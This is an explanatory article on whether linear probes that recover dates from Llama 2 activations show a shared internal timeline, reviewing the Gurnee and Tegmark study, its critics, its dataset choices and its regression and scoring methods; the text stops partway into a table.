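# Year directions in language model activations

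## What a year direction is and what is disputed about it

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Internally, it works on long lists of numbers. After the model processes a name like "Marie Curie", a very simple formula applied to those numbers gives a fair estimate of the year she died. Similar formulas estimate the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. Each formula picks out a direction in the space of these numbers, called a year direction.

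Critics of this work accept that the formulas predict dates but dispute why they do. The model may place everything it has learned about on one common timeline, or it may store a separate fact about each person or song. Alternatively, the date may be predictable from the words that tend to appear near a name in the training text.

### How a probe gets a year out of a name

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97% of the place and person names he studied span more than one token in the open research model Pythia-2.8B, with a median of three tokens per name.

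The model looks up a fixed starting list of numbers for each token, then runs the tokens through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the Llama 2 models that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. An activation here means the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of a name. In Llama-2-7B it consists of 4,096 numbers.

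The last token of a name matters because these models pass information only forwards through a text, so it is the first point where the whole name is available. At layer 0, before any attention step has run, the activation at the end of "Marie Curie" is just the starting list of numbers for the final fragment of "Curie" and contains no information from "Marie".

A linear probe turns an activation into a year. It multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and a probe had the weights 300, −200 and 50 and the constant 1500. The sums below use invented activations for three real people.

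| Name | Activation | Sum | Predicted year | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | (−1, 2, 0) | 1500 − 300 − 400 + 0 | 800 | 814 |
| Isaac Newton | (1, 0.5, 1) | 1500 + 300 − 100 + 50 | 1750 | 1727 |
| Marie Curie | (2, 1, 0) | 1500 + 600 − 200 + 0 | 1900 | 1934 |

The year direction is the list of weights, (300, −200, 50), pictured as an arrow. Moving an activation along the arrow raises the predicted year. Moving it at right angles, for instance by (2, 3, 0), does not change the prediction, because 300 × 2 = 600 and −200 × 3 = −600 cancel.

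Researchers find the weights by regression. They take thousands of names with known dates, compute the weights that best reproduce those dates, and then measure the error on names they kept out of the fit. The language model never changes, and nobody asks it for a date. All the information about what a year is, and which year belongs to which training name, enters through the probe. Because a probe has thousands of adjustable weights, it can produce an orderly scale from information that is not ordered in the model, and much of the dispute is about this possibility.

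The search for a year direction applies the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store recognisable properties (sentiment, truth, date) as directions in their activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concluded that earlier work has not consistently treated the hypothesis as falsifiable. According to the survey, a claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place inside the model, the definition of the property and the data. By that standard, "Llama 2 has a year direction" is too vague, unlike a claim about the year of death of some 7,000 held-out historical figures, at the last token, in layer 24 of Llama-2-7B.

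*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. For example, stretching the whole activation space along one axis changes the angle between two year directions, but a linear probe with adjusted weights can still recover the year. Evidence from angles therefore depends on a convention about which spaces count as the same, unlike evidence that a working probe exists.

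### The 2023 result and its two abstracts

The dispute began with *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which appeared online in October 2023 and then at ICLR. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models three sets of place names and three sets of dated items: historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books; and *New York Times* headlines. A linear probe on the activations predicted the year of death, release date or publication date of items it had not been fitted on, and for year of death it explained about four fifths of the variance. The paper also reported that the representations were robust to changes in the prompt and shared across types of entity, and that single neurons tracked the date fairly well without a probe.

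The paper drew attention because of an ongoing disagreement about what a system can learn from next-token prediction. One view is that a model trained this way learns a huge number of facts about which words follow which, and another is that predicting text well enough forces the model to build some internal version of what the text is about. A timeline inside the network looked like evidence for the second view, and the paper presented it that way. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such claims, counted 1.6 million views on the social network X while the paper was still spreading.

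The first abstract, as he quoted it, ended by supporting the view that models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The last sentence of the published abstract is more cautious. It begins "While further investigation is needed" and credits the models with the "basic ingredients of a world model". But the published paper still makes stronger claims elsewhere. Its abstract contrasts "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and claims evidence for the latter. Its discussion still concludes that next-token prediction, given enough data and a large enough model, suffices for learning "a literal map of the world".

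Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, thought the map of places was a nice result but not a very surprising one. Word vectors from a decade earlier could already work out that Paris minus France plus Italy is closest to Rome, and small models had predicted coordinates well. A reader of his newsletter pointed to a 2009 paper by Louwerse and Zwaan that used an even older technique. These precedents concern places. For time, the closest relative is the automatic dating of documents. Early work in that field dated Dutch texts from the frequencies of single words, as Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. Gurnee and Tegmark knew the geographic literature. They thought an earlier study had found "limited" geographic knowledge in small models because the models were too small, and they took their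 own result as confirmation. They did not test the older word vectors on their own set of names.

### Three readings of the same score

Under the shared timeline reading, the model places all dated things on one scale. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture the most ambitious version, in which the model has a coordinate system made of reference points at several levels of detail, represents each item as a combination of the nearest points, and uses the result to represent absolute position. For dates, the coarse points might be eras and the fine ones decades. Three years later, Feuerstein and colleagues still take the 2023 result as evidence of grounded representations. They also subtract the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, then rank other texts by their position along it. This recovers a good chronological order for State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019.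 But speeches contain a lot of vocabulary typical of their year, so this ordering fits the word association reading at least as well.

If a model represents dates on one shared timeline, a direction fitted on historical kings and composers should also put songs and headlines in chronological order. A probe trained without anyone from the seventeenth century should still place people from that century between those from the sixteenth and the eighteenth, and it should get the order within a century roughly right.

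The attribute lookup reading requires much less of the model. The activation could contain thirty on-off numbers, one for each century from 1000 BC to AD 2000, and the model could have learned which one to switch on for each famous name. A probe could then give the seventeenth-century number a weight of 1650, the eighteenth-century number a weight of 1750, and so on. Its predictions would never miss by more than about fifty years, and on figures spread over three millennia it would explain more than 99% of the variance. But the order of the centuries would come only from the probe's weights, which were fitted to the researcher's labels, and nothing in the model would put the seventeenth century before the eighteenth.

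Some of the best support for this reading comes from Gurnee and Tegmark. They describe a date as one kind of fact, and note that earlier studies had traced the recall of facts about a subject to the early and middle layers, typically at the subject's last token, which is where they probe. They expected the same or similar components to produce the dates. They also left open when during training a model organises separate features of the form "is in place X" into a coherent geometry. When they removed whole countries from the probes' training data, the probes got the relative position of the missing country right but appeared to have memorised absolute positions. This result is mixed and concerns space, not time, but it shows a probe supplying part of the map.

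If the probe works by lookup, it should do badly wherever it has no label to use. For a century absent from the training data, it has no weight to apply, so its estimate should be far off. If the model stores only eras, the probe's ordering within an era should be close to random, while a model that stores exact years would do better. The probe should also fail differently on obscure names than on famous ones, because when the model lacks a fact, the probe has nothing to build an estimate from. A case from outside the dating literature shows why the distinction matters. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that could navigate Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. A consistent street map would have let it reroute, but it had relied on a patchwork of local guesses that worked only while the streets stayed the same.

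Barenholtz makes the strongest case for word association. Writers describe historical figures in the vocabulary of their eras, so the names of contemporaries appear near similar words. A model trained to exploit such patterns will give contemporaries similar activations, and a probe can then sort them by date even if the model has not built a timeline. His evidence is that static embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector learned from the words around it, support much of the same prediction without a network processing the name. He does not claim that language models lack world models. Their advantage over static embeddings could come from richer associations or from something different in kind, and he says his comparisons cannot fully separate the two.

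If Barenholtz is right, the accuracy of predicted dates should depend on vocabulary. For example, a twentieth-century person whose name and neighbouring words suggest ancient Rome should be dated too early. He proposes testing this with items whose true dates differ from those their vocabulary suggests.

The readings overlap, and one theoretical result makes the timeline hard to distinguish from word associations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. It proves that in word-embedding models this kind of symmetry produces orderly shapes, such as a circle of months, and it traces the smooth line of historical years to the same source. The shapes persist even when every sentence containing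 two months is removed, which the paper explains by a hidden variable that governs the statistics as a whole. An orderly line of years could therefore arise from co-occurrence alone. Finding one would be evidence against the reading that the model has only century labels, but it would not by itself refute word association.

### Marcus's objection, and what the authors concede

Marcus did not question the numbers but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models", and that a quantity can track time without representing it. He passed on a joking comparison by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati: the number of web hits for a claim also correlates with physical reality, and nobody concludes that Google Search has a model of physics. The comparison shows how easily a quantity can correlate with the world. But it is little evidence of what happens inside a particular network,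 where researchers can alter the quantity and see what follows, as they cannot with a hit count.

Marcus quoted a sharper version of the objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The published world map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis proposed asking the model how far one of those cities is from a city the probe locates correctly, to see whether the answer uses the mistaken position. He bet at long odds that it would not. The same test for dates would check whether a model whose year direction puts a composer a century late also answers as if she had lived a century late. This is the right kind of test, but a negative result would be ambiguous, because the misplaced dots are the probe's estimates, and a probe can be wrong about a city that the model locates well in some other way. Davis also objected that the probe treats longitude as a straight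 scale when it circles back on itself, but this does not apply to years, which do not wrap around. Marcus has since extended the charge to generative AI in general in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*.

Gurnee and Tegmark concede that they had "barely scratched the surface" of how the model learns, recalls or uses its representations of space and time. Causal experiments were hard to run because their models had trouble with basic questions about relations in space and time unless they reasoned in several steps. But elsewhere in the paper they call the date-tracking neurons very strong evidence that the model "makes use of" the features. The first statement is safer, because a neuron can track the date without anything later in the network depending on it.

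### What a result has to pass

A high score on held-out names is compatible with all three readings. To tell them apart, a claimed year direction has to pass a series of checks:

1. The dated names are ones the model could plausibly have learned about, and no information leaks from training names to test names, for example through two songs by the same artist.
2. The probe predicts dates for names outside its fit, at a stated layer and model size.
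3. A straight line describes the years adequately. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits a curve to the same artwork dates in Llama-2-7B and uses it to steer the model.
4. The probe does better on activations than on static embeddings of the same names, and the gain goes beyond a sharper version of the same sorting.
5. It orders people within a century, and it can place people from a held-out period.
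6. One direction serves people, artworks and headlines alike.
7. Changing an activation along the direction changes what the model goes on to say about dates.
8. Its errors for obscure names grow in a way that the favoured reading can explain.

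## Choosing the dated names and recording the activations

A poorly chosen list of names can make a probe's score too low or too high. The probe will fail on people who rarely appear in the model's training data, regardless of how the model represents dates. The score will be too high if the test names have more in common with the training names than their period. Gurnee and Tegmark built three lists of dated items, and most of their filters guard against one of these two problems.

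| List | Items | Dates | Label | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Year of death | The 350 most famous people who died in each decade |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 1950 to 2020 | Release date | At least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over 2018–2020 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 2010 to 2020 | Publication date | First ten print pages, five news desks, no question marks |

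### Historical figures

*Age dataset* (Annamoradnejad and Annamoradnejad, 2022) gives birth and death years for 1.22 million people, inferred from volunteers' entries in all the language editions of Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark took their names from this collection and kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. They give no reason for the limit, but collections of notable people lean towards the recent past. In *age dataset*, a copy of this collection on the website Hugging Face, 71 of the first 100 people died after 1800. Without a limit, a probe could keep its average error small by placing almost everyone in the last two centuries.

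The limit does not spread the names evenly over three thousand years. At 350 per decade, 300 decades would supply 105,000 people, nearly three times as many as the list contains. Barenholtz, who reanalysed the released file, divided the figures into five blocks of roughly equal size, and the earliest block runs from 935 BC to AD 1150. That works out at about 33 people per decade, against about 340 per decade afterwards. So four out of five people on the list died after 1150, and a score for the whole list mostly reflects how well the probe dates them. (The file also contains deaths as late as 2021, although the paper gives AD 2000 as the limit.)

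Most ancient decades had fewer than 350 candidates in the collection, so the fame filter removed no one and even obscure people were included.

Where the filter did operate, it ranked people by their identifier in Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database that gives every person, place or thing a number beginning with Q. Gurnee and Tegmark call this an imperfect measure of fame. According to a blog post by the software company Wolfram (2020), Wikidata began by creating an entry for each existing Wikipedia page, in order of some measure of popularity, so a low number loosely tracks how prominent the page was at the time.

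Wikidata identifiers are only very loosely connected to fame. Plato (Q859) and Albert Einstein (Q937) have low numbers, but the Hugging Face copy, which appears to follow the order of the identifiers, lists eleven Chilean politicians and the Dutch footballer Piet Kraak before either of them. Ranking people this way makes Kraak the most famous person who died in the 1980s, ahead of Bob Marley, Jorge Luis Borges and Indira Gandhi.

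Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, instead ranked each entry by its number of Wikidata links and by the length of its Wikipedia article, averaged the two ranks, and sampled from the top tenth. This measure depends on how much editors have written about a person, which is closer to what matters for a language model than the order in which entries were created. Their samples were much smaller, with 1,000 people for each kind of date.

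The lists of names also have a language bias. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that their place names come only from the English Wikipedia and favour the English-speaking world. The historical figures come from all editions, which creates nearly the opposite problem. *A Cross-verified Database of Notable People, 3500BC-2018AD*, by Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, covers 2.2 million people from several editions, a third of whom do not appear in the English one. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, so it may have learned almost nothing about a person with a long article in Slovene or Polish. Barenholtz could find entity vectors trained on the English Wikipedia for only 63% of the figures, against 89% of the places. This suggests that the list of figures contains many people the model had little chance to learn about, and an error on one of them is weak evidence about how the model represents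 dates.

### Songs, films and books

The artworks come from DBpedia, a database built from the structured parts of Wikipedia articles. The threshold of 5,000 page views over three years is fewer than five views a day. Gurnee and Tegmark explain the threshold when discussing places, where they used page views as a rough guide to whether a language model should be expected to know an item.

Because the page views are from 2018 to 2020, a song from 1955 passes the filter only if it has kept an audience, while a song from 2017 may pass because it was recently in the charts. Classics therefore probably make up a larger share of the early songs on the list than of the late ones, and a probe may date the two groups with different accuracy for that reason alone.

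Many titles are too generic to identify a work. A model that reads only the pronoun *It* cannot connect the word with Stephen King's 1986 novel. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore included the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It" and "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody".

The added name could also let the probe date a work from its creator alone. If the training set contained "Queen's We Will Rock You" and the test set contained "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", the probe could learn that activations following "Queen's" date to the 1970s. It would then date the second song well even if the model had never stored anything about it. To prevent this, Gurnee and Tegmark split the list by creator, so that all of Queen's songs are in the same set.

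The split stops the probe from learning Queen's dates from the labels, but the model may still encode them. If the model has learned that Queen was a band of the 1970s and 1980s, attention can carry this information to the last token of any Queen song title, where a probe trained on other bands can decode it. A fairly accurate date for "Bohemian Rhapsody" may therefore reflect the band's career rather than the song's release. Checking whether the probe puts a single artist's songs in the right order would be one way to separate the two.

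The probe can also use a name's type as a shortcut to its date. Songs make up most of the list, and Gurnee and Tegmark note that the types are not spread evenly over time. Activations that only separate songs from books would therefore still contain some information about dates.

### Headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark took *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 from a collection covering thirty years. To select headlines about events that could be placed in time, they kept only articles from the first ten pages of the print edition and from the Foreign, National, Politics, Washington and Obituaries desks, and they removed headlines containing a question mark. A headline such as "Is Coffee Good for You?" could run in any year, so its date would only add noise to a probe's training data. Some headlines that could run in any year will still pass the filters, such as one about the state of the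 roads.

To date Dante's death, the model must have learned when he died, but a reader can often work out a headline's date from its words. Anyone who remembers the pandemic can date one of the paper's examples, "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", to about 2020 without having seen the article. Word association could therefore produce a good score more easily on headlines than on the other lists.

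Headlines also carry a risk of leakage. A big story produces headlines for days or weeks, and a random split will put some in the training set and others in the test set. The probe can then date a test headline by its resemblance to training headlines about the same election or earthquake. Gurnee and Tegmark do not describe grouping headlines by event in their ordinary split. In a separate test, however, they removed a whole year of headlines at a time from the training data, which keeps most stories from appearing in both sets. The probe's errors on the missing year rose only slightly, which suggests that this kind of leakage adds little to the score.

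### Which date to use as the label

The date of an artwork or a headline is simple to choose, but a person has at least a birth date and a death date, and the order of two people can depend on which one the researcher picks. George Washington was born 24 years before Mozart and died eight years after him. Gurnee and Tegmark used the year of death and gave no reason, although their released file also contains birth years. The choice can hardly change the score when the dates span three thousand years, because a lifetime is short by comparison. It does matter for ordering people within a century, and for finding out whether the activations track birth, death or the years in which a person was active.

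The labels can be true dates or the model's own answers. Heinzerling and Inui labelled each person with the year the model gave when asked. For the philosopher Karl Popper, Llama 2 answers 1902, which is correct. When the model answers wrongly, a probe that reproduces the mistake is scored as wrong against the true date but right against the model's answer. Scores against true dates therefore depend on both the model's knowledge and how well the probe reads it, while scores against the model's answers measure only the probe's reading. A high score against the model's answers does not show that those answers are accurate. Because the two studies used different labels, their scores are not directly comparable.

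### From a name to a row of numbers

Dante Alighieri, who died in 1321, is one of the paper's examples, and the steps are the same for everyone on the list. A program places a special beginning-of-text marker in front of his name, then splits the name into tokens, perhaps "Dante", "Al", "igh" and "ieri". It adds no sentence, question or date.

The program then runs these tokens through Llama-2-7B. After each layer, it copies the 4,096 numbers at "ieri" and ignores those at the earlier tokens.

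The copied numbers form one row of a table, and that row is labeled 1321. Each layer has its own table, so Dante has a row in each. With all 37,539 figures, each table holds about 154 million numbers for Llama-2-7B. It holds twice as many for Llama-2-70B, the largest model in the family, because each activation there has 8,192 numbers. About a fifth of the rows go into the test set.

Barenholtz repeated this recording by running the same names through Llama-2-7B. Using the original data split, he came within about 0.01 of the published R². He also compared his activations for 60 random names per model and list with a separate calculation, and the two were almost identical.

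Reading at the last token is awkward for names that share an ending. "Louis IX of France" ends in "France", as do the names of many French kings from other centuries, so attention has to carry whatever distinguishes him from them to that last word. Gurnee and Tegmark dealt with a similar problem in their list of places by changing "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that they would not be reading at a common state name. They describe no such change for people.

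For headlines, they also tried adding a full stop and reading the activation there, and this was the only change they tested that notably improved the score. They conjecture that the model uses full stops to store a summary of the sentence that has just ended. Part of the gain may instead come from reduced noise in the activation, because the last word of a headline varies and often has nothing to do with the date, whereas a full stop always starts as the same list of numbers. No experiment in the paper distinguishes between these explanations.

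### What happens when the prompt changes

Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the activations again with different text around the names, to test whether the year direction appeared only when the prompt asked for a date. They used the base versions of Llama 2, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, so a question in front of a name is just more preceding text for these models. The results for Llama-2-70B were as follows.

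| Change to the input | Effect on the score | Explanation offered in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| A question asking for the date, placed before the name | Little or none | An intuition: the model benefits from preparing for any later question about the name |
| Ten random tokens before the name | A clear drop | None; the size of the drop surprised the authors |
| The name in capitals | A smaller drop | A likely cause: capitals interfere with assembling the name from its tokens |

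Asking for the date may add little because of how the models learn. A model that processes "Dante Alighieri" in a text cannot predict whether the next sentence will be about his poetry, his exile or his death, so it helps to have all of this information ready at the end of the name. This remains an intuition, because the experiment shows only that the score stays the same when the question is added.

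The explanation for the effect of capitals has more support. Earlier studies had found that the first layers of a language model join the pieces of a word into a unit. "DANTE ALIGHIERI" breaks into different, usually shorter pieces than "Dante Alighieri", and the model has seen them together far less often. Gurnee and Tegmark say that this joining step likely fails for names in capitals, but they did not test it.

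The results with random tokens are harder to interpret, partly because the tokens differ from name to name. The question is almost the same for every name, so it shifts all the activations in a similar way, and a probe fitted on them can absorb the shift in its constant. The random tokens shift each activation in a different direction, which adds noise that the probe cannot subtract. Part of the drop may therefore come from this noise and not from any loss of the date. Using the same ten random tokens for every name would have separated these effects, but the paper reports no such control.

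Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations "robust" to prompting in their abstract and "fairly robust" in their discussion, and the drop with random tokens fits the weaker wording better. Even full robustness would not rule out any of the three readings. Whatever the question, the model could be recalling a stored date for the name, placing the name on a timeline, or using word associations attached to the name.

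## Fitting the probe and scoring it across layers and model sizes

Given a table of activations for each layer, with a year for every row, a year direction can be found by regression. The main difficulty is the number of weights. A probe on Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights and only about 22,700 training headlines to fit them, fewer than three headlines per weight. An unrestricted regression would partly fit coincidences in the training data. If one of the 8,192 activation values happens to be high for a few training headlines from March 2014, the regression will give it weight, and its predictions for new headlines will get worse. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

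### Ridge regression

Call the table of activations A, the list of true years Y and the list of weights W. Ridge regression chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The part before the plus sign adds up the squared differences between the true years and the predicted ones. The part after it adds up the squared weights and multiplies them by λ (lambda), a number the researcher sets. If λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, a large weight is worth having only if it removes a lot of error. The sum has a single lowest point, and a formula gives it directly:

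W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

AᵀA measures how the activation numbers vary together, and AᵀY measures how each of them varies with the year. I is the identity matrix, so the λI term adds λ to each diagonal entry of AᵀA. Because the solution is a formula, the same data and λ always give the same direction.

An example with one number per name shows what the penalty λ does. Three people died in 1600, 1700 and 1800, and their activations are −1, 0 and 1. Subtracting the average year leaves offsets of −100, 0 and 100. Then AᵀA is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, AᵀY is 100 + 0 + 100 = 200, and the weight is 200 ÷ (2 + λ), so a larger λ gives a smaller weight.

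| λ | Weight | Predicted offsets | Predicted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −100, 0, 100 | 1600, 1700, 1800 |
| 1 | 66.7 | −66.7, 0, 66.7 | 1633, 1700, 1767 |

Without a penalty, the predictions are perfect. With λ = 1, a weight of 100 has a penalty of 100² = 10,000, while a weight of 66.7 has a penalty of 4,444 and a squared error of 2,222, for a total of 6,667 after rounding. The smaller weight has the lower total, and it pulls every prediction towards the average year.

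With real data, the penalty shrinks some weights more than others. If the training set contained a thousand copies of these three people, the weight at λ = 1 would be 99.95, so the penalty barely affects a pattern that holds across many names. With only the three people and activations of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the right weight would be 1,000, but λ = 1 would cut it to 19.6 and the predictions would stay within two years of 1700. The probe's predictions therefore depend mainly on date information that produces large differences between activations.

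If λ is too low, the probe keeps the coincidences, and if it is too high, all the predictions shrink towards the average. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out validation. For each candidate value, this method fits the probe on all but one training name and records the error on the omitted name. It repeats this for every name and keeps the λ with the smallest total error.

Leaving out each name in turn and refitting would take about 30,000 fits for each value of λ on the list of historical figures. Ridge regression can get the same errors from a single fit by dividing each name's ordinary error by 1 − h, where h measures how much the name influences its own prediction. In the example with λ = 1, the person who died in 1800 has an error of 33.3 years and an h of 1/3, which gives 50 years. Refitting without that person gives the same result if the average year stays fixed at 1700. The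 remaining activations are −1 and 0, so the weight is 100 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50 and the prediction is 50 years too early.

Leave-one-out validation does not split artworks by creator, as the test does. It removes a single song and leaves the artist's other songs in the fit, so it tunes λ for a slightly easier task than the test and probably sets it a little too low. This would make the published scores for artworks slightly worse than they could be.

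### Three ways to score a probe

The most common score is R². It compares the probe with someone who gives the average year for every name:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the squared distances from the average year)

For the three people above with λ = 1, this is 1 − 2,222 ÷ 20,000 = 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse probe scores below 0.

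The Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the predictions. The same three predictions are in the right order, so their correlation is 1, although two of them are 33 years off. A probe that compresses or shifts the scale can therefore have a high Spearman correlation and a poor R².

Gurnee and Tegmark added a third score, the proximity error, because an error of 500 km on a map is much worse on the crowded east coast of the United States than in Siberia. The score also applies to dates. Suppose the probe dates Isaac Newton's death to 1750, 23 years late. The proximity error is the fraction of test figures whose predicted dates are within 23 years of the true date, 1727. With 300 such figures out of 7,500, it would be 0.04. The same 23-year error for a figure from antiquity would give a much smaller proximity error, because the list has far fewer people from that period.

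### Scores by layer and by model

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe at every layer of three Llama 2 models and six smaller Pythia models, which have between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). For every list, the scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Their curves start at layer 1, so they leave out what a probe can predict before the network has done any processing. For year of death in Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz reports an R² of 0.31 at that point.

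They tabulated the scores at 60% of each model's depth, which is layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Historical figures | Artworks | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

A researcher who tries every layer on the test names and reports the best one will get a score that is partly luck. Using one fixed depth avoids this. Barenholtz avoided it by setting aside a fifth of the training names, choosing the layer that did best on them, and then scoring only that layer on the test names. For Llama-2-7B this was layer 24, where the R² for year of death was 0.78. The score at layer 19 was almost the same, as we would expect if scores level off across these layers.

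Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters removes nearly half of the unexplained variance for artworks and about two fifths for headlines, but less than a quarter for historical figures. The proximity error follows the same pattern, falling from 0.258 to 0.182 for headlines but only from 0.129 to 0.115 for historical figures. A plausible explanation is that the list of historical figures includes obscure people, and a larger model cannot learn facts that are missing from its training text, but no experiment tests this.

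Larger models also have longer activations, so the probe has more weights, which could explain part of the gain from size. Barenholtz checked for this by reducing the activations of both his models to 300 numbers per name. The score fell from 0.78 to 0.76 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.70 to 0.67 for Pythia-2.8B, so the gap between them remained.

Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the gap between the two families comes from the amount of training text, two trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 300 billion for Pythia. Model size alone cannot explain it, since the largest Pythia model has almost as many parameters as the smallest Llama 2. But the families also differ in the kinds of text they were trained on and in how they split names into tokens. The developers of Pythia released copies of each model saved at many points in training, which makes a direct test possible. If the amount of text explains the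 gap, the scores should climb steadily from one copy to the next.

### What an R² means in years

R² measures errors relative to how spread out the true dates are, so equal scores on two lists can hide very different errors. Rearranging the definition gives the typical error in years:

typical error = spread × √(1 − R²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the true dates, and the typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. For the historical figures, Barenholtz reports a spread of 482 years for people who have an entity vector and 396 for the others, or about 450 together. The calculation below assumes that artwork dates are spread evenly over 70 years and headline dates over 10, which gives spreads of about 20 and 3 years. The results are rough estimates made for this comparison, and none of the papers reports them.

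| List | Assumed spread | Estimated error, Llama-2-7B | Estimated error, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 450 years | about 210 years | about 180 years |
| Artworks | 20 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Headlines | 3 years | just under 2 years | about 1.5 years |

Headlines have the lowest R² but by far the smallest errors in years. At an R² of 0.75, the error would be about 225 years for historical figures, 10 for artworks and 1.5 for headlines. The probe could therefore have a high R² for historical figures and still regularly put people in the wrong century.

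The error for a typical person is smaller than the table suggests. Barenholtz found that half of Llama-2-7B's predictions fell within 95 years of the true date of death, and half of Pythia-2.8B's within 133 years. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 210 years, half would be within about 140 years. Llama-2-7B's lower median means that most of its predictions are fairly close but a minority are off by several centuries. That minority dominates R² because R² is calculated from squared errors.

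The spread of dates also affects R² comparisons between groups within a list. An error of 200 years gives an R² of 0.83 for the people with an entity vector and 0.75 for the others, because the others' dates lie closer together. A lower R² for one group of names therefore does not by itself show that the probe dates them less accurately.

### Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network

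A linear probe applies the same weights to every person's activation. If the model encoded dates in some more complicated way, for example with one set of numbers for ancient people and another for modern ones, a more flexible probe should do better. Gurnee and Tegmark tried a neural network with 256 units. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then combines the 256 results into a year. For Llama-2-7B, this network has over a million weights, compared with 4,096 for the linear probe.

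The network scored at most slightly better than the linear probe. On Llama-2-13B it was better on all three dated lists, by at most 0.014. On Llama-2-70B the two probes differed by 0.007 or less. On Llama-2-7B the network was worse on every list, and on headlines it scored 0.467 against the linear probe's 0.564. Gurnee and Tegmark take the comparison as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, "or at the very least" that a linear probe can decode it.

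The weaker claim is safer because the Llama-2-7B scores suggest a problem with the network. Two of its 256 units are enough to reproduce any linear probe, so a well-fitted network should not score a tenth lower than one. It most likely overfitted, which is easy with a million weights and only about 23,000 headlines. A network that does worse than a linear probe on this list might also miss a modest curve in the data. The comparison rules out large gains from this kind of network on lists of this size, but leaves open whether the years lie along a curve in activation space from which a linear probe can still predict them well.

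### Probes on a few components

Even a linear probe has thousands of weights, and Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that this allows "substantial memorization". They therefore also fitted probes to activations that they had reduced to far fewer numbers with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Projecting an activation onto the top ten directions reduces it to ten numbers, and a probe on these has ten weights and a constant.

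As Gurnee and Tegmark added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They read this as a sign that the model represents time explicitly. In their view, the order of dates appears among the top dozen components because it accounts for much of the variation between activations, and the remaining weights only convert the model's scale into calendar years. The results also fit a weaker explanation, in which a few components that separate broad eras would put most names in roughly the right order, and more would be needed to get the distances right.

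The top components can also be about something else entirely. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the first several sorted the names by type, such as songs and books. PCA never sees the dates, so it ranks a direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the variation has anything to do with time. Four invented artworks illustrate the problem:

| Artwork | Activation | Year |
|---|---|---|
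| Book | (−10, −1) | 1960 |
| Book | (−10, 1) | 2000 |
| Song | (10, −1) | 1960 |
| Song | (10, 1) | 2000 |

The largest variation is between books and songs, so PCA's top component is the first number. All the information about dates is in the second number, so a probe restricted to the top component predicts 1980 for every input and gets an R² of 0.

Partial least squares (PLS), the method Heinzerling and Inui used, avoids this by using the dates to choose directions. Its first component is the direction along which the activations vary most strongly with the year. In the example, the first number contributes 200 − 200 − 200 + 200 = 0 to this relationship and the second contributes 20 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 80, so PLS picks the second number and the R² is 1. With real data, one component is rarely enough, so PLS removes what the first explained and repeats the search on what remains.

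For each kind of date, Heinzerling and Inui fitted PLS to activations from prompts that asked for that date for each of 1,000 popular people. They took the activations at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the network. They varied the number of components, and the table gives the best R² and the number that achieved it.

| Model | Birth year: R² | Components | Death year: R² | Components |
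|---|---|---|---|---|
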